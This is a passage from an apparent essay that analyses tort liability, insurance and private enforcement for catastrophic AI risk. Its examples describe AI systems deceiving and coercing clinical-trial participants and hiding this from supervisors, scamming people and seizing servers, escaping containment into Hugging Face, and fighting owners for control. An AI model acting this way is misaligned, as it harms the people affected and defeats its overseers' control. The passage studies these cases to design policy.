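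Developers could also try to pay with the benefits they expect to create. The commenter who calculated the $100 billion imagines OpenAI promising to keep 9% of the universe instead of 10%. In theory this would easily cover the charge, but it would make OpenAI no less dangerous. Yet if developers couldn't count future benefits at all, the charge might block something with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of making it perfect.

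### The November 2026 lawsuit

Four American non-profits are asking a public court to forbid the risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, and from letting AI systems run research into more capable ones.

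The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
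- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community's health, safety or property. They say they have a right to sue because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

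Private plaintiffs who win under this law can get a court order or recover money they lost to the defendant, but they can't get damages. The non-profits can therefore use the law to ask for a ban, but not to make the companies pay everyone for the risk.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a document filed for its share sale two days before the lawsuit, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

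Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the plaintiffs will have much more trouble justifying the court order they want. He says they tend to assume that developers can't control a model because they don't fully understand it. But people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. This is close to Friedman's point about the pilot, and it is fair but limited, because a pilot can cite a long record of flights and crashes, while a developer has no comparable record for catastrophes.

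No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no defendant had filed a response. News outlets don't appear to have reported a ruling since.

Even if the non-profits win, they won't have shown that any objector can veto AI, because a judge would first have to decide that the law supported them. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, describes an earlier case in which its writer asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii, where he lives, until OpenAI could show that it had proper safety measures. If his refusal had been enough to keep ChatGPT out, he would have decided for the whole state.

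In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request, which was still pending in mid-November, would let OpenAI continue once an outsider was checking its work. That gives the judge an option between a total ban and no protection.

In the pure version, an agency could get an order like this only if the developer's agency had already agreed to let an arbitrator stop development. The developer would want payment for agreeing, and each agency would have a reason to let another one pay.

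Bot Mutiny also describes a separate lawsuit, which CBS News reported, that makes the opposite complaint. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

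## Losses larger than a developer or insurer can pay

The non-profits suing in San Francisco can't ask for damages, but damages would do little to deter a catastrophe anyway, because no developer could pay for the losses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

A developer in this position is judgment-proof, like the company with $1 billion that risked a $20 billion accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models the problem mathematically. If a developer has assets A, and each year has a probability p of causing a loss L, then on average it can expect to pay:

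expected payment per year = p × (the smaller of L and A)

Suppose a developer has $200 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe. (The first two figures are invented.) The expected harm is 0.1% of $16 trillion, or $16 billion a year, but the developer can pay at most $200 billion, so its expected payment is $0.2 billion a year. It bears 1.25% of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest. That share equals the developer's assets divided by the loss, so it doesn't depend on the yearly risk.

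Now suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. It prevents $8 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth having. But it saves the developer only $0.1 billion, so a developer that cares only about money won't take it.

Shavell points out that the problem affects what companies choose to do as well as how carefully they do it. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even though it would build something else if it had to pay for all the losses. Similarly, a developer might train a model that it would never train if it had to pay the full $16 trillion itself.

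### Finding someone with more money

Judgment-proof companies buy too little insurance voluntarily, and here 98.75% of the premium for full cover would pay for other people's losses. Compulsory insurance can help, but only up to the amount insurers can pay. That limit was about $10 billion for one policy in 2024, according to Weil on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

The law could instead forbid companies to do dangerous things unless they have enough money to cover the losses they could cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out people who ought to take part. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. A company willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant should run it, even if it doesn't have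 millions. Requiring developers to have $16 trillion would effectively ban frontier AI development.

Another option is to make the developer's owners liable too. If a parent company that could raise $3 trillion shares the liability, the expected payment rises to $3 billion a year, or almost 19% of the expected harm. The precaution then saves the group $1.5 billion, which is more than it costs. Shavell says this works to the extent that the owners have assets of their own at stake and can control what the company does.

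Voluntary contracts could produce this remedy more easily than most. Lenders already ask parent companies to guarantee their subsidiaries' debts, and a protection agency could do the same before it agreed on a court. The pure version might start from a better position than American law, which normally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. Without a state, shareholders would have that protection against strangers only if the strangers' agencies had accepted it. (This is an inference from David Friedman's model.) But an independent developer has no rich parent company, and even $3 trillion would cover less than a fifth of the loss.

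### Negligence as a partial answer

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Strict liability has advantages, but it doesn't by itself change the 1.25%. Shavell found that a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes may take more care under a negligence rule than under strict liability.

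Under negligence, a company that takes enough care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. If a court would accept the precaution in the example as reasonable care, taking it saves the developer the whole $200 million under negligence, compared with $100 million under strict liability. That isn't enough to justify spending $1 billion, but the developer would take an equally effective precaution costing $150 million, which it would refuse under strict liability.

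Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer not liable if it had chosen the safer one. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell its managers that good safety practices might save the company from bankruptcy, which they couldn't argue under strict liability.

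He also gives a more detailed example, and its figures show where negligence stops working. A developer with $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected payment if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
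| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it costs $60 million, including the expected payment, while the advanced one would cost $75 million. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million and owes no damages. Negligence gives a better result here because it makes the advanced programme the less expensive choice.

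Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would also give the developer a significant reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, but the financial incentive alone would be too small. The programme costs $200 million, and escaping liability can save the developer at most $100 million, its expected payment if it takes no precautions (2% of $5 billion). If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do best to return to the basic one and risk being found negligent. A less demanding standard would lead it to take more precautions.

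Protection agencies could agree to either strict liability or negligence, as in the earlier bargaining example. They might sensibly choose strict liability for harms that developers can pay for and negligence for larger ones.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's main answer to the judgment-proof problem is to charge developers before a catastrophe, while they can still pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation, for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

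In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system clearly wasn't doing what its owners wanted, and they were lucky that its goal was only to finish a trial. Suppose a jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

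The $2 billion award covers the whole $2 billion risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk.

The same calculation applies to the developer with $200 billion. Its expected payment leaves $15.8 billion of expected harm a year uncovered, and near-miss damages would have to make up that amount. The award therefore depends on how often near misses happen:

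| Chance of a near miss each year | Award needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $31.6 billion |
| 10% | $158 billion |
| 7.9% | $200 billion |
| 1% | $1.58 trillion |

If the chance of a near miss is 10% a year, the scheme works very well on paper. If the $1 billion precaution halves the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe, it saves the developer $7.9 billion in expected awards for near misses and $0.1 billion in expected payments for the catastrophe. The total, $8 billion, is exactly what the precaution is worth to society. But if near misses happen less often than about once in 13 years, the award is more than the developer has, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

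Weil accepts that his plan fails if developers expect few near misses. He told the AXRP podcast that it doesn't need many actual cases, because developers who expect to pay will take care beforehand. One of his examples of a near miss is an AI system that scams people to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down. Robin Hanson, an economist with a rival proposal, thinks near misses are probably much more common than extreme disasters. That seems plausible for clumsy systems, but less so for a model clever enough to behave until it can't be stopped.

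Weil also worries that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a measure that only halved near misses would save the developer $7.9 billion but hardly make anyone else safer. He would therefore award the largest punitive damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is right in principle, but a jury would need to know how a precaution affects a disaster that has never happened.

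Juries would hear experts from both sides on how bad the accident could have been. Weil says the juries' estimates don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction. He also argues that any regulator has to estimate the same risk before anyone has seen how the system fails. Both points are fair, but random errors matter more when an award is close to everything the developer owns. If a jury doubled the $158 billion, the developer would go bankrupt without paying the second half.

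American law is a bigger obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits how far they can exceed the compensation. In the clinical trial, they would be 200 times the compensation. Economists have argued for decades that punitive damages should make up for the cases that nobody brings, but courts haven't adopted the idea. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to work than persuading judges.

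Private arbitrators would have no such precedents to overcome, so agencies could write damages for near misses into their agreements. The developer's agency would want payment for agreeing to this, as it would for agreeing to orders to stop development. A victim's agency would also be tempted to describe every accident as a near miss to collect the damages.

Near-miss damages also require someone willing to claim them. The incident in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face looks a lot like a near miss, but Hugging Face's chief executive said he didn't plan to sue.

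### Precautions that stop both kinds of accident

Weil uses the same incident to support his more hopeful claim that precautions against ordinary losses also make a catastrophe less likely. Weakened safeguards and failed containment let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, and he expects the worst disasters to involve the same failures.

If he is right, a developer might take the $1 billion precaution because it also reduces smaller accidents. The precaution saves the developer only $0.1 billion a year on the catastrophe, so it would have to save at least $0.9 billion a year on smaller accidents. If it halves those losses too, the developer must be paying at least $1.8 billion a year for them. A developer that pays $0.2 billion a year for smaller accidents would save $0.1 billion on them and $0.1 billion on the catastrophe, so it would not take the precaution.

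The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that small and large accidents can have the same cause, but much weaker evidence that paying for small accidents would lead a developer to fix that cause, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have paid Hugging Face anything.

Weil was more cautious in 2024, when he said that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary harm might not reduce catastrophic risk by a similar amount, though he saw no strong reason to expect this. Biological weapons are probably the clearest case where they wouldn't. A developer that stops its model from helping terrorists make a virus may prevent one enormous disaster but hardly any small claims, so an insurer with a $10 billion limit has little reason to pay for the work. Containment best supports Weil's argument, because an escaped model will often do some modest damage before any catastrophe.

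### Hanson's formula

Hanson wanted a policy that people could support whether or not they expected a catastrophe. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He would make developers strictly liable, require them to insure, and calculate damages with a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

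D is what the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose in advance, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
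- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3, and an accident does $10 million of harm. If none of the eight conditions applies, the developer owes $20 million. If four apply, it owes $1.62 billion, and if all eight apply, it owes about $131 billion. A developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid accidents that look like the start of a takeover, even if they do little damage.

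This would suit private arbitrators, who could apply a formula that the agencies had already accepted, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the agencies would first have to agree on M and F. An agency that expects a catastrophe would want much higher numbers than one that doesn't, so they would have to deal with their disagreement about probability when they negotiate the formula.

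Weil told AXRP that the formula seems arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions the same weight, and many of them are matters of degree. In the Hugging Face incident, the system was plainly an agent and could do many kinds of task, which meets two conditions. Lawyers could argue at length about two more, whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent and whether taking credentials counts as stealing property. If F is 3, counting those two as met would multiply the damages by nine. Weil would rather have juries estimate the risk directly, even roughly. He agrees that a simpler formula would be valuable if somebody found a good one, and says legislators could require juries to follow it.

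Hanson's post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks a catastrophe is very likely, as saying he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply, *foom liability*, at first treats the scheme as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection prefers it to any ban or pause likely to be adopted. It suggests that the most ambitious developers should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Adding $100 billion of insurance to the developer's $200 billion would raise its share of the expected harm from 1.25% to just under 1.9%.

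### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers would pay the part of a catastrophe's cost that the responsible developer couldn't. He modelled the idea on state funds that make American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

Five developers with $200 billion each have $1 trillion between them. If one of them has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $16 trillion catastrophe, the group's expected payment is $1 billion a year, or 6.25% of the expected harm. That is five times the share one developer could pay alone, but victims would still bear nearly 94%.

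The developer that creates the risk already stood to lose everything, so the extra pressure has to come from its rivals. If it takes the $1 billion precaution, each of the five developers saves $100 million, for a total of $500 million, so the precaution wouldn't be worth buying even if they cooperated perfectly. Ten such developers, with $2 trillion between them, would break even. Five would have reason to share the cost of a $400 million precaution, as long as none of them held out for the others to pay.

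Ben Gil Friedman thinks developers might monitor one another, insure one another, or share safety techniques that make everyone's models less risky. Sharing techniques seems the most promising of the three because a developer can do it without letting competitors inspect its secrets.

He would charge riskier developers a larger share of the bill, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. The federal agency that insures bank deposits charges banks in a similar way. But as with cyber insurance, measures of size don't measure how careful a company is. A developer would owe the same share after doubling its containment budget, and would owe less for a smaller model even if it trained that model badly.

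His example of a voluntary scheme is the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have set up, even though the firms compete fiercely and could buy cover elsewhere. Those firms share claims that they would otherwise have to pay themselves. Developers have no similar reason to volunteer, because shared residual liability makes them pay claims that nobody would otherwise pay. They might join to avoid stricter regulation, or because bystanders' agencies insisted, but without that pressure the scheme would have to be compulsory.

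### Nuclear accidents and terrorism

American nuclear operators already share liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which would cover a thousandth of a $16 trillion loss. Above the $16 billion limit, the law protects the industry from further claims and leaves Congress to decide how to help the victims.

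There isn't much evidence that sharing the cost of accidents made reactors safer. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, initially capped at only $5 million per reactor. Operators didn't create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants, until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident seems to have frightened them into monitoring each other, which the possible $5 million bill had not done. Plants became safer afterward, but federal regulators also tightened their rules, so it is hard to say how much the operators' own inspections contributed. Today's larger payments might provide a stronger incentive, but no accident has tested them.

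Weil reports that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested in 2024 that the Price-Anderson Act might be a good model for AI. He objected that the act limits what companies owe, which makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He argued that regulators can relax liability for nuclear plants because they know how to make them safe, but that nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI model. In 2026 he wrote more favourably about the act's shared payments. This is consistent with his earlier objection, which was to the limit on liability.

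Nuclear operators and insurers could set up an insurance pool by contract, but they couldn't limit the claims of neighbours who hadn't signed it. That limit depends on the state. In the pure version of Friedman's model, which has no state, the neighbours' rights-enforcement agencies would have to accept the limit, presumably in return for payment.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the government to share private insurers' terrorism losses after many of them stopped covering terrorism. The act requires insurers to offer this coverage. When an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. The scheme covers at most $100 billion a year, about 0.6% of $16 trillion. Weil says Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

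The act has kept terrorism insurance available, but it offers little evidence about how such a scheme would affect safety. The government paid no claims under it in the first two decades. It charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover money afterward through a surcharge on policies. An owner who makes a building harder to attack therefore gets no discount on the government's share of the coverage. The buyers of terrorism insurance also don't create the risk, whereas a similar scheme for AI would cover the companies that do. It could therefore encourage the carelessness that Trout expects from companies hoping for a government rescue.

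A backstop of this kind needs money from taxes or compulsory surcharges. The agencies in David Friedman's model could keep reserves or insure their own customers against AI disasters, and Shavell notes that victims who buy such insurance don't depend on the culprit's ability to pay. But their insurers can also run out of money, and the insurance doesn't prevent the disaster.

### Liability or regulation

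These limits are central to Weil's dispute with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. Weil wanted to rely mostly on liability, while they wanted lawsuits mainly to fill the gaps until regulation arrived.

Weil's best argument for strict liability is that AI developers are in a better position than regulators to find new precautions. Regulators can require the precautions everybody already knows about, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep looking for others. Under negligence, it can stop once it meets the usual standard. Weil's opponents worried that strict liability would discourage useful AI, since developers would pay for all of its harm without collecting all of its benefits. He replied that governments can subsidise the benefits without excusing the harm.

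Ramakrishnan objects that subsidies would have to be extremely precise. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could help a hacker. A strictly liable developer has a reason to refuse even if it receives a large general subsidy, because providing the code can only add to its risk. Under a negligence rule, a court could instead ask whether providing the code was reasonable.

The two also disagree about which decisions negligence law can cover. Weil says courts usually ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making, so they may never ask whether a developer should have built a dangerous model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already ask whether some products should have been sold at all. In a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He seems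 right that a court could treat the release of a model the same way, though it is less certain that many judges would.

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that liability can make developers avoid learning about their own models, because a test that reveals a danger also gives plaintiffs evidence that the developer knew about it. This could do a lot of damage, since most of what anyone knows about frontier models comes from the developers. Liability can also favour riskier choices. If a developer lets anyone download a model, victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attacker used it, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers usually has records of who used it.

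Weil's compulsory insurance provides a partial answer, because insurers would charge secretive developers more, but only for losses that the insurers could pay themselves.

A developer that has already caused a disaster may also become more reckless. Suppose it has $200 billion and expects a court to award $300 billion against it. The award would take everything it has, so it may rush out an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. He suggests making directors personally liable if they hadn't hired independent investigators before a catastrophe, and awarding extra damages when a developer fails to investigate or disclose harm, but he doubts that such measures would be enough.

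In 2024 Ramakrishnan also wrote a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He suggested that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged. He now says they are emerging, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks before anybody gets hurt. Weil has also made concessions. In 2024 he accepted that direct regulation might be necessary for models anyone can download, and in 2026 he wanted public oversight of risks too large for insurers.

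For losses of $16 trillion, the arithmetic supports Ramakrishnan's position unless near misses are fairly common. Weil's is stronger for accidents that a developer can pay for, which are much more numerous. Shavell thought the flaws in each remedy were a reason to combine them. He observed that safety rules can work even on a company with no money, but they depend on the regulator knowing what to require. A company that obeys them also doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

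Private organizations can also set rules that apply before an accident. Ramakrishnan would let private firms check compliance if the law gave them the power. In the pure version, the agencies could agree that the developer pays $1.5 billion for every year in which inspectors find it hasn't taken the $1 billion precaution. A company with $200 billion can pay that, so the penalty would deter it even though damages for the catastrophe wouldn't. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be about twice as large.

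The developer's agency would want at least $0.9 billion a year to agree to the precaution, which costs $1 billion and saves the developer $0.1 billion. The bystanders would gain far more than that, so David Friedman's reasoning implies that both sides could gain from a deal. But each bystanders' agency would again do best to let the others pay.

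## Developers who stay outside, and firms that dominate

A developer might refuse every deal the agencies offered and stay outside the system. It would carry no insurance, hire no certifier, and accept no arbitrator for harm its models did to strangers. A public court could still rule against it in the hybrid version, but in the pure version the other firms would have to make staying outside worse for the developer than joining.

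### Why an agency for thieves loses

Friedman deals with this problem in *The Machinery of Freedom*, where the outsider is a protection agency set up by the mafia to shield its members from the consequences of stealing. The agency could ask other agencies to accept a court that approves of theft, but it would have to pay their customers more than the thieves took from them. Otherwise it would have to refuse arbitration and fight every other agency.

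Friedman expects the mafia's agency to lose those fights, because stolen goods are worth less to a thief than to their owner. If a television is worth $500 to its owner and $200 to a thief (invented figures), owners will pay more to stop thefts than thieves will pay to continue them. The honest agencies can therefore outspend the mafia's agency, which fights a "hopeless war". Murderers do even worse, since there are hardly enough of them to support an agency.

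The argument depends on three conditions, which television theft meets fairly well. Victims must know who is harming them, because an agency can't fight an unknown culprit. The harm must come soon, since people pay less to prevent distant losses and may not believe in them. And each victim must be able to buy protection for himself, or everyone will wait for somebody else to pay.

Friedman doesn't apply this argument to AI developers, so this is an inference. Suppose a developer saves $100 million a year by refusing insurance and certification, and its carelessness does $400 million of harm to strangers. In principle, the victims could outspend it four to one. But if they can trace only half of the harm to the developer, they will pay at most $200 million to stop it. If that harm appears twenty years later, preventing it is worth only about $75 million today to people who discount the future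 at 5% a year. The developer can then outspend its victims, and their position weakens further when their agencies wait for one another to act.

Several victims of this year's break-ins didn't know who had attacked them, or even that they had been attacked. In *The Anarchist Reply*, an essay for Reason, Friedman accepts that a private court might be unable to make a defendant hand over evidence if he had never agreed to do so. The court could still draw conclusions from his refusal, but that would help only if the victims already suspected the developer.

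A developer also differs from the mafia in that people welcome most of what it does. Its agency could arbitrate burglaries and broken contracts, as other agencies do, and refuse only cases about AI. The other agencies would then have to decide whether to end a useful relationship over that one refusal.

They might also have no right to act, because Friedman's agencies have no rights over outsiders except to defend their own customers against coercion. A developer that merely lacks insurance has done nothing they may punish, unless the risk counts as coercion, which was the difficulty with the revolver. An agency that shut down a harmless data centre by mistake would owe damages, just as it would for arresting the wrong man. That liability is a sensible restraint on agencies chasing burglars, but with a possible catastrophe it would encourage them to wait for proof that might come too late.

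### Model weights from abroad

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission.

The strongest recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55 in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, but an outsider can now download a model close to what the best American developers were selling in the autumn.

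A developer outside any private scheme isn't necessarily reckless. Moonshot removed material about hacking from its model's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than the last one.

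Friedman's argument doesn't apply well to published weights. If a criminal used Kimi to attack a hospital, the hospital might eventually identify the criminal but would probably never learn which model he had used. Even if it did, defeating Moonshot wouldn't remove the copies that other people had already downloaded. In Friedman's argument, the thieves lose their protection when the honest agencies destroy the mafia's agency. To get a similar result with Kimi, the agencies would have to stop Moonshot before it published the weights, when the model hadn't yet hurt anybody.

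They would also have to reach a company in China. If China still had a government, an American agency that tried to collect damages by force would face a state, and Friedman calls defence against states the hard problem.

Some potential victims would also pay to keep weights public. Hugging Face, for instance, needed a model it could run itself to investigate the break-in it suffered. An efficient bargain might therefore let developers publish some models' weights but not others', depending on how much each model helped attackers and defenders.

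### Who would join a boycott

Agencies that couldn't defeat an outsider might still persuade other companies not to deal with it. In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, the economist Bryan Caplan (1993) divides boycotts into two kinds. He explains that a self-interested boycott needs no enforcement, because nobody wants to trade with a known cheat. An altruistic boycott, such as one against uncharitable people, requires boycotters to give something up mostly for the benefit of others, so it needs coercion or strong conviction.

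Customers who boycotted a careless developer would often be acting altruistically. A hospital has a selfish reason to avoid a model that leaks its patients' records, but much less of one to avoid a model that endangers strangers. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who switched from Kimi to Opus would pay twice as much, and almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

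Cloud providers have more power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most people who wanted to run it would have to rent computers, so cloud providers could still obstruct them after the weights were published. A provider that feared an escaped agent might do this to protect its own business. Without that fear, it would have little reason to give up a sale and inspect what its customers were running.

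Chip suppliers could do the most to stop a new model, because nobody can train one without chips. Nvidia sells so many of the advanced chips that its refusal would hurt a developer even if no other supplier joined in. But Nvidia would lose money by refusing. The United States government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China instead of relying on suppliers to turn down orders.

A refusal by insurers wouldn't currently mark a developer as an outlaw, because so many insurers already exclude AI from ordinary policies that careful and careless companies alike are uninsured. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that most policyholders haven't checked whether their policies do.

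Boycotts also get harder to maintain as more companies join. In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (2005), Cowen and Sutter describe merchants who boycotted cities whose princes had seized traders' goods. As fewer merchants visited a city, each one became more valuable to the prince, so he had more reason to treat them well, and merchants had more reason to break the boycott. Similarly, the last cloud provider willing to serve a careless developer would be able to charge it a very high price.

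Merchants solved this problem by forming guilds that expelled members who broke a boycott. Guilds then often used their power to keep newcomers out of the trade.

### How many firms there would be

Friedman warns that protection agencies, which would own much of the society's weaponry, could join together and become a government. He thinks this might be practical if only two or three agencies served the whole United States. If there were 10,000, customers of any group that began acting like a government would hire other agencies to protect them from it.

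Friedman guesses that the number of protection agencies would be nearer 10,000 than three, because he thinks an agency protecting a million people would be well above the most efficient size. He illustrates the value of easy exit by imagining a world where everyone lives in a trailer and speaks the same language. If the president of France announced new military taxes and conscription in that world, everyone would have left the country by the next morning. In his essay for Reason, Friedman says that if efficient agencies were so large that only a few could exist, they would probably find theft more profitable than protection and combine into a government.

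The number of frontier AI developers is much closer to three than to 10,000. Four companies made the five models in Willison's comparison, and the non-profits' lawsuit in San Francisco named five American developers. Adding the leading Chinese developers might bring the worldwide total to about ten.

Few insurers can take on large AI risks. Trout expected nobody to sell much more than $500 million of cover. Larger policies would depend on reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and a handful of companies such as Munich Re and Swiss Re dominate that business. Perhaps no insurer could cover a catastrophe. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't even cover all of its copyright settlement.

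There are few frontier developers and few insurers able to cover them, for reasons that don't apply to Friedman's agencies. Patrols are local, so a small agency can run them well. Training a frontier model costs a great deal even if it has few customers, and an insurer needs a lot of capital to survive one very large claim. However, Friedman was worried about armed firms. Five unarmed insurers could agree to overcharge developers, but they couldn't tax people who weren't their customers.

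### Whether firms that cooperate will also collude

Tyler Cowen thinks even a large number of protection agencies might not prevent collusion. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), he calls protection a network industry, meaning that competitors have to cooperate to serve their own customers. Banks do this when they accept each other's cheques. Most cartels fail because members secretly cut prices or new firms undercut the cartel. A network can expel members who cheat and refuse to deal with new firms, which may put both out of business. Cowen expected a network of protection agencies to turn into a monopoly that could collect taxes.

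Friedman (1994), in *Law as a Private Good*, replied that protection needn't work this way. As Powell and Stringham (2009) summarise his argument in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, contracts made only between pairs of agencies do nothing to help the whole industry collude. Friedman compared them to contracts between grocery stores and their suppliers.

In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen answered that people would choose an agency inside the dominant network even if an outsider was cheaper, because they wouldn't want other agencies to ignore their agency's decisions. He contrasted this with supermarkets, whose customers don't mind if their store is in a price war with another one.

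Cowen also attacked Friedman's account of why outlaw agencies fail. An agency could attract criminals by promising never to hand over a guilty customer, so competition alone might reward it. Cowen thinks such an agency would fail because the others would attack it or cut off relations with it. But they could do the same to an honest agency that undercut their prices. A market with too many agencies to organise a cartel would also have too many to punish an outlaw.

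Cowen thinks the relevant number is how many independent bodies can make a final decision. He says police forces and local governments in the United States collude even though there are very many of them. He also doubts Friedman's claim that businesspeople are less likely than politicians to seize power. He thinks the two groups have similar temperaments, and that the owners of a private network could keep the profits of a coup.

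Cowen and Sutter (1999) extended the argument beyond protection in *The Costs of Cooperation*. They pointed out that the conditions that help a group provide public goods also help it run a cartel or practise racial discrimination.

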